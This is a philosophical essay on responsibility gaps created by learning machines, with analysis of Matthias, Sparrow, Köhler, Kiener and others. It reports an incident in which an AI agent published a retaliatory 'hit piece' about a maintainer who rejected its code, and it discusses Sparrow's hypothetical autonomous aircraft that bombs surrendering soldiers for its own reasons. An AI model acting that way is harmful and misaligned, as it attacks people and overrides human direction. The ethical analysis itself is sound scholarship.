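# Responsibility gaps in machine learning, and whether a machine that is a full moral agent would close them

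## What it means to be responsible, and what a gap is

A responsibility gap occurs when someone ought to be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in a 2004 article about machines that learn from their surroundings. Ethicists and lawyers have since applied the idea to autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and medical software. Much of their disagreement comes from older questions about what it takes for anyone, human or not, to be responsible.

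The overview article *Responsibility Gaps* retells one of Matthias's cases, a system that diagnoses lung cancer. It learns to recognise cancer cells in microscope images of needle biopsies. Its builders made sure that it would hardly ever miss a cancer, but took much less care to prevent false alarms. Suppose it reports cancer in a healthy patient, who stops working and starts treatment before anyone finds the error. She wants to know who did this to her. Her doctor relied on a system with a good record, the engineers never wrote the rule that flagged her slide, and the system is software.

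### Excuses and incapacities

Causing a harm is not enough to make someone morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused it, but it is doubtful that he is to blame. Most accounts therefore require more than causation, and the Encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that they tend to share: a causal link between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. The causal link and the freedom to choose together make up the control condition, which requires that the agent had suitable control over what happened. Philosophers still dispute how much control is suitable and whether it includes having been able to act otherwise.

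The knowledge condition covers both what the agent knew and what they should have known, and the second changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released a computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself, as an experiment. It spread much faster than he expected. Worms were almost unknown then, so his surprise may have excused him, but nobody would accept that excuse today. The condition is hard to apply to the builders of the lung system. They could not have known that this patient's slide would set off a false alarm, but they knew that some slides would, and they went ahead.

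Someone who fails one of these conditions on one occasion has an excuse. The question of an excuse doesn't arise for a toddler who pulls a pan of hot water onto her brother, because she lacks the capacities that would make it fit. The classic treatment of this difference, P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), sorts the pleas that soften resentment into two groups. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" concern the act. They change how we see the injury, but leave the agent as responsible as anyone else for whatever comes next. "He's only a child" concerns the agent, and gives us reason to stop expecting of him what we expect of adults. Later writers, following Gary Watson, call pleas of the first sort excuses and those of the second exemptions. The border between child and adult is blurred. Strawson observed that parents deal with creatures who are increasingly capable of taking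 part in moral life, so their treatment of a child is a compromise that steadily shifts from mere training towards the attitudes adults take to one another.

In the lung case, the humans may have valid excuses and the software is exempt, so the patient may have nobody to hold responsible. Making the machine a full moral agent, with every capacity for responsibility that a normal adult has, would remove its exemption, which is the basis for the claim that it would close the gap. But such a machine could still have an excuse, as adults often do.

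The toddler and the software lack something more than the power to act. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines free will as intentional agency, choice between alternatives and causal control over the resulting actions, but argues that moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. *No One to Blame* (2026) distinguishes *moral incapacity*, where an actor cannot bear responsibility at all, from *sanction incapacity*, where those who would blame it cannot sue, fine or imprison it. A legislature could remedy part of the sanction incapacity by giving software legal standing and a bank account, but this would not remedy the moral incapacity.

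Others can still wrong the toddler. In philosophy, a moral patient is a being whose interests count for their own sake, and a moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly. Normal adults are both. A machine might in principle be either without the other, so evidence that it can act on moral reasons would not settle whether anyone could wrong it.

### Four senses of one word

Even when an agent has the general capacity, "responsible" can mean several things. Susan Wolf's example of the fictional tyrant JoJo, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, shows how these meanings differ. JoJo's father, an evil dictator, raised him to be the same kind of sadist. JoJo now imprisons, tortures and executes his subjects, and is happy to be the man he is.

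JoJo's cruelty is clearly his own, in the sense called attributability: it shows what he values, and we can judge him for it. Even an involuntary thrill at an execution would tell us something about his character, though he could hardly give a reason for it. Answerability means owing others an explanation. JoJo judged the order to execute worth giving, so the families may demand to know why he gave it. Accountability goes further, since it makes a person a fair target of resentment, sanction or punishment. Wolf argues that it may be unfair to hold JoJo responsible in this sense, because his upbringing left him unable to see fully that what he does is wrong. Liability is a duty, usually a legal one, to make good a harm with or without moral fault. If JoJo fell, a new government could have a duty to compensate the families even though it had tortured nobody.

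Not everyone accepts these divisions. David Shoemaker treats the first three as distinct forms of responsibility, whereas Angela Smith thinks a single notion of answerability can cover them all. Attributionists such as T. M. Scanlon would hold JoJo accountable simply because the cruelty is his. Liability is the easiest to separate from the rest, and separating it matters because the new government can pay, but it is less clear that it can apologise. *Responsibility Gaps* raises the same doubt about a newly appointed chief executive who apologises for conduct they had no part in.

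In each of these senses, responsibility is a relation with four parts: someone is responsible for something, to someone, by some standard. A lawyer, for example, is responsible to a client for behaving in certain ways, according to certain standards. Backward-looking judgments have the same four parts. The doctor in the lung case may be responsible to the patient for a wrong diagnosis by the standard of ordinary medical care, but not responsible to a criminal court for the same diagnosis by the stricter standard that applies there. "No one is responsible" is therefore incomplete unless we add for what, to whom and by what standard. Even if no one is to blame before a court, someone might still owe the patient an explanation.

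### What makes a gap

Some writers use the term "responsibility gap" loosely. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025), for instance, applies it wherever it is "indeterminate" who can justifiably be held responsible. That wording covers cases where somebody is responsible but nobody has found out who.

One such case occurred in early 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps to maintain the programming library Matplotlib, closed a code change submitted by an AI agent called "MJ Rathbun" because the task was open only to human contributors. The agent then published what PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* called a "hit piece" about him. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that, for a time, no one claimed responsibility. The agent had an operator all along,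 but people did not know who it was. In mid-February the operator came forward, still anonymous, and apologized, but claimed, according to The Decoder, not to have commissioned the post or read it before it was published. Only then does the question of a responsibility gap arise, and there may well be none, since a person who lets a program publish under its own accounts and does not read the results looks more like someone who should have known than someone with an excuse.

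Better tracing of causes would solve the first problem but would not close a true gap. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon argue against the hope that transparent systems will eliminate gaps. They point out that one could map every connection between cause and effect and still find nobody who had enough control or knowledge to be responsible.

The definition also excludes mere accidents. When a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, the owner may want someone to blame, but no one thinks that someone ought to be to blame. The definition depends heavily on that "ought", and Johannes Himmelreich has proposed a test for it. *Responsibility Gaps* sets out his account, on which a gap exists when a "merely minimal agent" (one that acts without the capacities for responsibility) does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the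 same would have been responsible. The storm does not meet these conditions because it is not even a minimal agent.

The third clause also distinguishes accidents from possible gaps in the lung cases. If the slide was so ambiguous that a careful pathologist could have misread it, a human in the system's place would have had an excuse, and the false alarm was an accident. If any competent pathologist would have called the slide healthy, a human who called it cancer would have been at fault. The same error by the machine can leave a gap only if the builders' decision to tolerate false alarms was reasonable, because otherwise the builders are at fault.

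Himmelreich's first clause also implies that a full moral agent could never leave a gap, whatever harm it caused, because a full moral agent is by definition not a minimal one. The overview article instead describes a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that a case seems to call for and the amount that anyone can fairly bear. This description is vaguer, since it relies on intuitions about amounts, but it settles less in advance and allows for partial gaps. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients, three of whom eventually died. Bad software, inadequate testing, overconfidence and poor follow-up on accident reports all contributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a "problem of many hands", in which many people contribute to an outcome and it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. Several people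 involved with the Therac-25 could have acted differently, so there was some responsibility. There would be a gap only if their modest shares added up to less than three deaths seem to call for.

### Four gaps

Responsibility has several senses, so there may be several kinds of gap. The best-known list comes from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. It is still in use, for example in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which applies it to teams of humans and robot swarms in disaster response. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's labels need some care, because their "moral accountability" is a form of answerability, and their "culpability" is close to accountability in the sense of fair blame.

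A culpability gap opens when no human is a legitimate target of blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a car crash. One company built the car, another supplied its digital systems, and a third its learning software. Data came from other drivers' trips, and public agencies set the standards and licensed the driver. The crash was avoidable, yet none of these parties could individually have predicted or prevented it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry less about unsatisfied anger than about incentives, because people who can always offer a good excuse have less reason to take care.

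The moral accountability gap concerns people's ability to explain their decisions to one another. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis, even when it is correct and there is nothing to blame her for.

Public accountability is officials' duty to explain their conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or a court, which can question them, pass judgment and impose consequences. When some US states handed welfare decisions to digital systems, private contractors could not or would not say why the systems had failed. Discretion had moved from caseworkers, whom citizens could confront, to programmers and data analysts whose work the public seldom sees.

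The fourth gap, in active responsibility, is forward-looking. It exists when the people who should prevent harm do not recognise that duty or cannot fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their effects on privacy are not her concern, and soldiers who know they must use a new weapon lawfully but cannot, because they lack the training or the strength to resist pressure from superiors.

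*Responsibility Gaps* objects that these are different problems under one name, with different causes and remedies. Software that explains its outputs could help a citizen get an answer from an agency but still leave the crash victim with no one to blame. The objection is fair about the fourth item. The manager has a duty and neglects it, so her case is a poor example of a harm for which no one is responsible. But the list shows that a remedy for blame alone would leave much unresolved.

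### Being responsible and holding responsible

So far we have assumed that we first find out whether someone had control and knowledge, and then decide whether to resent or punish them. Strawson gave philosophers a reason to doubt that order. He began with what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. If someone treads on my hand while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I won't resent it in the same way. Reactive attitudes are responses to the good or ill will that people show, and they express a demand for a certain degree of regard. We make that demand on behalf of others when we feel indignant, and of ourselves when we feel guilty. Strawson contrasted these attitudes with the objective attitude, in which we see a person as something to manage, treat or train. He wrote that we can fight or even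 negotiate with someone we see this way, but not quarrel or reason with him.

On a strong reading, which Watson made prominent, responsibility consists of these attitudes. People are responsible because we tend to respond to them in this way, and no deeper fact underlies the practice. Oimann and Tollon call this the response-dependent view. On the rival response-independent view, the attitudes are at best a fairly good guide to facts about responsibility that hold whether or not we have those attitudes.

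An obvious objection to the first view is that practices can be mistaken. Toddlers would not become blameworthy just because most people began to blame them. Defenders usually reply that a response counts only if it is *fitting*, meaning that there is the right sort of reason to feel it. R. Jay Wallace similarly argues that facts about responsibility depend on our practices, but that those practices include a commitment to fairness, by which we can criticise them. These replies work, but they bring capacities back into the account, since the natural explanation of why resentment does not fit a toddler is that she cannot yet understand the demand it expresses. Philosophers still disagree about whether capacities matter in their own right or because our practices make them matter.

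Which view one takes bears on whether one sees a gap at all. Oimann and Tollon sorted seven authors in the debate and found that all those who believed in gaps took the response-independent view. The choice of view also changes what a machine would have to be. If being responsible comes first, the machine needs the right kind of control, knowledge and moral understanding, and it makes no difference whether anybody ever resents it. If holding responsible comes first, people must be able to have the kind of relations with the machine in which resentment and forgiveness have a point. This second test is hardly easier. Strawson counted anyone "wholly impervious to the self-reactive attitudes" among those we exempt, so a machine that gave flawless reasons for its conduct but could feel no guilt or remorse might pass the first test and fail the second.

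## How machine learning weakens human responsibility

In the lung-cancer case, the doctor and the engineers seemed to have good excuses. Whether they do depends on how we normally divide up responsibility for machines. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, explains the usual arrangement with a candle. Everyone knows how to use a candle and what it will do, so someone who burns down her house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, responsibility falls on the maker, because exploding is not among the things that people expect candles to do. Machines that learn upset this arrangement, he argues, for reasons that we can set out in five premises:

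1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she had suitable control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. With ordinary machines, someone has that control. The operating manual sets out what the machine will do in normal use, and so passes control from the maker to the operator. The operator is responsible while the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the maker is responsible when it doesn't.
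3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts. No manual can describe its behaviour in advance, and neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. There is therefore a growing class of harms for which it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.
5. Society cannot give these machines up, because simpler machines cannot do the same work.

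The result is a responsibility gap if the machine isn't responsible either. Matthias says little about whether it is, since his subject is human responsibility. He also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes his conclusion look broader than it is, because liability doesn't require fault.

His elevator case fits the premises best. Software runs sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor tower and learns from the traffic. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it should learn to keep idle elevators waiting there, then adjust again when the conference ends. It learns by trial and error, so it is bound to make errors. Suppose an executive waits half an hour for an elevator and misses a meeting, which costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but could not have predicted or prevented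 this particular wait.

An obvious objection is that the manufacturer knew such errors would happen occasionally. Matthias replies in a footnote that even if 97 per cent of elevators run within 1 per cent of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors and therefore not "a useful answer to the responsibility question". But we often hold people responsible for taking risks. We blame a drunk driver for the harm he causes, even though he could not predict which pedestrian he would hit, or whether he would hit one at all. Much of the later debate is about whether knowing the odds is enough to make someone responsible.

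In the lung-cancer case, the excuse is instead that the programmers made a reasonable trade-off, since everyone knew beforehand that the system would raise false alarms. Matthias adds that a human expert could not check each result, because the system is meant for remote areas that have no senior pathologist. But the trade-off excuse would work equally well for a chemical test with the same error rate, and nothing in the case requires the system to go on learning after it enters service.

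Matthias also describes a Mars vehicle that a technician steers from Earth. It falls into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, so society bears the loss. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself using what it has learned about the terrain, and again falls into a hole. Matthias doesn't explain why the second loss is a responsibility gap and the first is only an accident. One possible answer is that a competent driver on the spot would have avoided the second hole.

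### Losing control by degrees

The evidence for the third premise is a short history of programming, in which programmers give up control a little at a time. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect any part of it, explain how it works and correct it, and any errors are hers. In a symbolic expert system, such as a program for finding faults in motors, she writes facts and rules, and the system searches for conclusions in an order that she no longer controls and may not know. Matthias thinks this loss of control is minor, since she can still read every rule and change the false ones.

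A neural network has no explicit rules for the programmer to read. It stores what it has learned in a large array of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs come close to the desired ones. She can run test cases and watch the results, but she cannot look inside the network to see what it has learned or, more importantly for Matthias, what it has failed to learn.

A network that stops learning before it goes into use stays as it was when the programmer tested it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results. If it keeps learning while in use, as it does in the elevators, it will soon differ from the system she tested. She also cannot aim to eliminate errors, because the system needs them to improve.

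In genetic programming, the designer no longer writes the program. Genetic algorithms start with many random candidate solutions, discard those that do badly and recombine the rest. The designer still chooses the symbols that make up the solutions, such as "left" and "right" for finding a way through a maze. In genetic programming, each candidate is itself a program, so machine-made code comes between the designer and the product's behaviour.

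Mobile agents also act away from their makers. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, the robot dog Sony began selling in 1999, that can change how it walks. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment and injures a child. Nobody at Sony chose the gallop or was there to stop it. Part of the control has passed to the surroundings in which the machine learns. The child's parents are part of those surroundings, but that doesn't mean they controlled the dog.

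This history shows that designers have lost control over the details of what their machines do, though they still have a good deal of control in other ways. Sony, for example, could limit the robot's speed, test it around obstacles, or decline to sell a version that invents new gaits. The first premise requires only "suitable" control, and Matthias never shows that control over the details is the suitable kind.

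### What has changed since 2004

Most of the large language models behind today's chatbots and AI agents learn during training and then keep the same weights until the maker releases a new version. The maker can therefore test the same model its customers will use, which the elevator company could not do. Matthias expected that useful machines would have to learn while in use, but this has turned out not to be true of all of them.

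A model's behaviour can still vary when its weights are fixed. It depends on the model's tools and on its context, which can include the operator's instructions, notes from earlier sessions, web pages and the output of other programs. A misreading that would lead a chatbot to write a bad paragraph can lead a model with access to files to delete them. The environment now affects the model mainly through its input, rather than by changing the machine itself as Matthias expected. No test can cover every possible input, so his point about prediction holds even if the model does not learn during use. But operators have a kind of control that the owner of the office tower never had, since they write the model's instructions and decide what it may access.

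Developers and users can also influence how an agent takes risks. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) distinguish proxy agents, which copy their user's attitude to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude to risk the developer sets or tightly limits. They warn that reckless agents might open responsibility gaps. Yet if a user asks for a reckless proxy, or a developer sells a reckless tool, there is an obvious person to blame. Blame is harder to assign when an agent with a sensible attitude to risk takes a reasonable risk that turns out badly.

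Neural networks are also less opaque than they used to be. Researchers can identify some patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to particular concepts, trace some of the steps from a prompt to an answer, and sometimes change the model's behaviour by strengthening or suppressing a pattern. Matthias was therefore too pessimistic about reading what a network has learned. But these methods recover only part of what goes on inside a model and cannot establish that a dangerous tendency is absent, so his worry about confirming what a network has not learned still stands.

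Learning in use has become a weaker explanation of why people fail to predict what these machines do, but the claim that people cannot supervise them as they work has become stronger. An agent can take hundreds of steps while its operator is asleep, and the operator cannot prevent any of them by reading a log in the morning. The idea that a manual can pass on control has also become weaker, because there is no list of the things a general-purpose model will do. Its maker can publish test results and known failings, but these only warn of the odds, like the footnote about the 97 per cent.

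The argument's weakest premise was always that society cannot do without learning machines. Society may need them for planetary exploration, but it does not need an agent that publishes blog posts about strangers. People who can choose whether to use a machine control at least that choice.

### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues for a responsibility gap in a different way. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The machine hasn't malfunctioned or mistaken its target. It acts for reasons, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or wanted to frighten the soldiers looking on. A human who did this would be charged with war crimes, so the bombing doesn't look like an accident. The case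 assumes a machine that acts for its own reasons, which is a much stronger assumption than that the machine is hard to predict.

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers, assuming they were not negligent. First, they may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle despite the warning. Second, and more importantly, a system that learns and chooses for itself can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

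The commander is the more natural candidate, and the one armed forces prefer. An officer who orders long-range artillery to fire accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, including those that existed when he wrote, but rejects it for a weapon that really chooses its own targets. The commander's orders influence such a weapon without determining what it does, so at some point it becomes unfair to hold her responsible for its choices. Since Sparrow also thinks we could not punish the machine, he concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible.

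In his view, requiring a human to approve each attack would not help much. Combat is becoming too fast for human decisions, and an enemy can jam the link between the weapon and its supervisor. Even a pilot who fires a missile herself may be relying on software that has marked an aircraft as hostile.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but understand too little to be responsible themselves. He holds that someone must be morally responsible for each death in war. Otherwise, he argues, we treat our enemies like vermin and deny their families an answer about who killed them and why. He concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

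The argument relies on the claim that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. That claim is too strong. A human soldier who shoots prisoners acts autonomously, but an officer who encouraged him, or who foresaw the shooting and did nothing, can share responsibility for it. Sparrow's example of child soldiers is also awkward for his argument. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses an almost identical case to support the opposite conclusion. If an officer arms a child who then kills civilians, most of us would hold the officer responsible precisely because he gave a weapon to someone he could not control.

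In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that a commander who refuses to use AI where it could reasonably reduce civilian harm may also have "dirty hands", meaning that she bears some guilt for the harm even if she had no blameless option. Filler places the burden on the humans who decide when and how to use force.

### Whether the humans escape

Himmelreich (2019) disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. He considers a commander who can choose whether to deploy the weapon, when deploying it risks harm and holding it back does not. She doesn't choose the target, but she controls whether there is any risk. More generally, he suggests that superiors can be responsible simply because they are in command. This answers the claim about control well, but he sets aside the knowledge condition. His argument is also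 less helpful when an officer's own superiors have left her no choice, or when holding the weapon back would be just as dangerous.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates the knowledge condition with a driver who has epilepsy. He knows he might have a seizure at the wheel but drives anyway, has one, and seriously injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car at the time and could not have known when the seizure would come, but he is still responsible because he knowingly took the risk. By the same reasoning, the paper holds that the occupant of a self-driving car is responsible if it hits a cyclist, since everyone knows that such cars can do this. A responsibility gap remains possible only where nobody could have foreseen the harm or where one of the other conditions for responsibility is not met.

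The example refutes the idea that responsibility requires control at the moment of harm. It also shows that a person can be responsible without knowing exactly what will happen, which answers the footnote about the 97 per cent. But it proves less about the self-driving car, because we blame the driver with epilepsy for taking an unreasonable risk. Every driver knows that cars sometimes hit cyclists, and we do not blame a careful driver whose brakes fail without warning. If a self-driving car drives more safely than its owner, choosing it may be the most responsible thing she can do, and she is not at fault for an accident just because she foresaw a small risk of one.

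In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) questions whether today's machines act on their own. He argues that automated cars and military robots have fairly sophisticated forms of agency, but that humans start, supervise and manage what they do, so we should think of the humans and machines as collaborating. He compares them to an adult and a child who rob a bank. The robbery is the adult's idea, but the child holds the gun and does most of the work while the adult watches, ready to step in. Nobody would think the adult less responsible because the child did more. Nyholm says the same of a person who supervises a car on autopilot, and of a company that monitors its cars and updates their software to fit its own views about how they should drive. The comparison doesn't settle how the person and the company should share responsibility.

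The philosopher Sebastian Köhler agrees about who is responsible in these cases but not about why. In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) points out that two people who go for a walk together share an intention, unlike two who happen to walk side by side. On Michael Bratman's account of shared intention, each must intend that the two of them do the thing together, their plans must fit together, and all of this must be common knowledge between them. An automated car can do its job without any of this. It only has to reach the destination, and the passenger only has to use it to get home. Putting the human in charge doesn't turn this into collaboration, because even people who act together under orders must intend to act together.

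Köhler thinks we should look instead at how people use things as instruments, including things with some agency, such as police attack dogs. The trainer must make the dog reasonably controllable and warn its handlers of the dangers, and the handlers must not take it where the risk to bystanders is too high. Someone who ignores these rules is responsible if the dog bites a passer-by. He argues that it makes no moral difference whether a 5 per cent risk to a bystander comes from a dog or from a randomly behaving machine. If anything, the rules for AI should be stricter, since designers have more control over a machine than trainers have over a dog.

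Köhler also uses this to address unpredictability. If nobody can predict how an armed robot will carry out its task, whoever sends it into battle is reckless and responsible for the results. If the robot is reliable but not perfect, responsibility depends on how large the risk was, how bad the harm could be, and whether everyone took due care. When they all did and the risk was small, Köhler says the harm was an accident and it is right to hold nobody responsible.

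Köhler's account is more convincing than Nyholm's, and it fits the agents of 2026 better. A person who leaves an agent running overnight is certainly using it, though she is hardly collaborating with it. The rules about instruments seem to apply more strongly when nobody is watching, though Köhler doesn't draw this conclusion because he assumes that machines act under supervision. These rules also eliminate many supposed gaps, because someone who gives an unreliable agent too much power is reckless.

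Whether these arguments rule out every responsibility gap depends on what we count as an accident. A police dog doesn't replace someone who could have been held responsible for its bites, but the lung system does the work of a pathologist, whom the patient could have blamed for a careless mistake. Suppose that careful people replace the pathologist with a machine that makes half as many mistakes. Patients are then less likely to get a wrong diagnosis, but those who do may have nobody to blame. For Köhler, such a patient has had an accident with an instrument. Sparrow would say, at least about deaths in war, that the victims were owed someone who could be held responsible. His principle has some force where people set out to kill, but it is much harder to believe that a patient has a right to have someone to blame as well as a right to careful treatment.

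Daniel Tigard goes further than any of these writers and denies that technology creates responsibility gaps. He argues that responsibility is a flexible practice with room for new kinds of technological entity. He is right that practices change, and people can correct a faulty system, restrict it or ask it for an explanation. But they can do much of this while regarding the system only as a thing to be managed, the attitude that Strawson contrasted with resentment. Flexible practices may therefore improve the machine but still leave the patient with no one whom it makes sense to resent.

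A responsibility gap would also matter less if we could achieve the purposes of holding people responsible in other ways. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* considers two of these purposes. One is to prevent the same thing from happening again, which a programmer can sometimes do by repairing the system, without punishing anyone. The other is to affirm the victim's worth, which a funeral can also do. Both points are fair but limited. A repair comes after the harm, whereas the prospect of blame gives people a reason to take care beforehand. A funeral honours the dead, but the family does not learn from it who, if anyone, wronged them.

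### Taking responsibility on

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that if no human is already responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, someone could volunteer to be. A high-ranking officer or a president should sign a "blank check" before any such weapon is used, accepting blame and punishment for whatever it does. She needs no causal connection to the harm beyond this agreement. They compare her to a ship's captain, who takes the blame for the crew's conduct as part of the job, and to a patient whose informed consent shifts some responsibility for the risks onto herself. In return, she has the prestige of high office. They say the weapons should not be deployed unless someone is willing to sign.

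This could work well as an incentive, because an officer who expects to go to prison for a robot's crimes will want to see the test results. But Champagne and Tonkens admit that the mechanism is the same as in scapegoating, except that the person consents instead of being chosen arbitrarily, and consent may not be enough. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener presents the objection as a dilemma. If the officer was not at fault, her agreeing to be blamed does not make blaming her appropriate, just as people do not become worthy of hatred by declaring that they are. If she was at fault, because she deployed a weapon that she should have known was unsafe, we can blame her for that whether or not she signed.

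Criminal law sometimes convicts people without fault, but Kiener argues that it does so mostly for minor, regulatory offences that carry little stigma, unlike a massacre of prisoners. Giving the officer more freedom to refuse would make the arrangement fairer, but she might then refuse, which would leave the gap open. The blank check can provide someone to punish, and perhaps someone to pay compensation, but it cannot make that person deserve the blame.

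Kiener's own, more modest proposal is that people can make themselves answerable for a harm, before or after it happens, by saying so, much as they can put themselves under an obligation by making a promise. They then have duties that include explaining what happened, apologising, checking on the victims and taking steps to prevent a repetition. He argues that victims have an interest in being *owed* these things because it marks the harm as more than a natural misfortune and gives them a say in what happens next, since they can insist on the explanation or release the other person from the duty to give one. Only people who had some part in developing or using the system can make themselves answerable in this way, because an apology from a stranger would be meaningless, or even insulting.

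This avoids the problem about fault, because someone can owe an explanation without having done anything wrong. It does not narrow the gap in blame, as Kiener accepts. It also depends on somebody being willing to step forward. He suggests, though, that doing so can be a duty when the harm is severe and nobody else can do it, and that an employer could make answerability a condition of certain jobs. Someone who accepts a duty to explain may still be unable to explain enough. The doctor in the lung case can say why the clinic bought the system and how often it is wrong, but if neither she nor the engineers can find out why it flagged this slide, she cannot give the explanation that the patient most wants.

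Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals already have such duties, whether or not they volunteer for them. The argument starts from ordinary cases of responsibility for what others do. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, and would think something was wrong with them if they only scolded the child, as a bystander might. Goetze calls the parents' position moral entanglement. It is unclear where their agency ends and the child's begins, and this gives them reason to take responsibility even though they are not to blame. Similarly, in Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, we expect the driver to feel something that a spectator would not.

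Developers are entangled with their systems in a similar way. Even when a machine learns its own behaviour, someone chose the data and the rewards and decided when to stop training. Goetze thinks that when an autonomous drone kills a child, the developers, along with the officers and politicians involved, owe the family an apology, an account of what happened and, where possible, compensation. The developers should also change the system, and perhaps give up their military contracts. The same entanglement entitles them to some credit when a system does good.

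This account improves on Kiener's proposal because the duty doesn't depend on anyone's consent, so a developer who ignores it does something wrong. Strangely, though, the account makes entanglement stronger the more central the connection is to a person's identity. An engineer devoted to her work would then owe the victims more than a colleague who made the same decisions but cares only about his salary. And because so many people are entangled to some degree, the family may still not know whom to ask.

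Goetze also grants that these people may not be blameworthy. The engineers could be right to apologize sincerely to the woman with the false diagnosis. But if they had taken every reasonable care, it would be unfair of her to resent them for what happened.

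## The argument that a fully responsible machine would close the gap

If the humans took every reasonable care, only the system that read her slide is left for the woman with the false diagnosis to blame. Blaming it makes no sense, because it lacks the capacities for responsibility. The closure claim is that the gap would disappear if the system had those capacities. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) give the simplest version in *Artificial agents*, though they don't believe that responsibility gaps exist. In this version, if the machine is a moral agent, we can blame it, and blaming it closes the gap.

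Philosophers have made a similar argument about organisations. David Copp describes a case in which an organisation does something wrong, but each of its members has an excuse or justification. He finds it hard to believe that nobody is to blame, so he concludes that the organisation itself must be a moral agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the organisation may be unable to respond to moral reasons, and that no intuition about blame, however strong, could give it that ability. The closure claim avoids this mistake because it concerns only what would follow if a machine had the capacities of a moral agent.

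Whether anything follows depends on the difference between an agent's general capacities and the case facts, meaning that it met the control and knowledge conditions for a particular harm and has no excuse. Different kinds of responsibility require different capacities and different facts. Liability, for example, may not require knowledge. We can therefore define a gap separately for each kind of responsibility, *s*, and set out the closure claim as an argument:

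1. A harm leaves a gap in *s* only if it calls for *s* and no agent has both the capacities for *s* and the case facts for *s*.
2. The machine is a full moral agent, so it has the capacities for every kind of responsibility.
3. For every kind of responsibility that the harm calls for and no human bears, the machine has the case facts.
4. Therefore, the harm leaves no gap of any kind.

The argument is valid, but the premise about case facts is easy to overlook. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks include it in their definition of a gap, which covers only cases where an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting. A designer can perhaps give a machine the capacities, but the facts depend on what happens each time it acts. Similarly, every adult in a town is capable of answering for a burglary, but most of them had nothing to do with it.

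### The lung system as a moral agent

If Matthias's lung-cancer system were a full moral agent, it would understand what a cancer diagnosis does to a person, and it could ask the clinic for another sample and feel remorse. Such a system might receive a badly stained slide and know that bad staining causes false alarms, but report cancer without asking for another slide because it has a long queue. The patient could then blame it, because it controlled the report and knew the risk, and being busy is no excuse. The same report from the ordinary system might have left her with nobody to blame, so full moral agency closes the gap in this case.

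In another case, the slide is fine, but the system misreads it. A coincidence in its training slides made one harmless type of cell look malignant, and neither the system nor its builders could have discovered this. The system still has all the capacities it had before, and it is sincerely sorry, but it has a good excuse because it examined the slide as carefully as it could. The patient has nobody to blame, even though any competent pathologist would have called the slide healthy.

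A defender of the closure claim can reply that this harm doesn't call for blame. Himmelreich's comparison with a human who had done the same doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on which human we imagine. The pathologist whom the system replaced would have been at fault, but one with the same misleading training as the machine would have had the same excuse. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks warn against taking humans as the standard without checking that the comparison is apt, and the apt comparison for a full moral agent is surely someone who knows as much as it does. This comparison favours the defender, but it means that full moral agency closes the gap in this case only by making the harm an accident, and the patient still has no one to blame, just as with the ordinary system.

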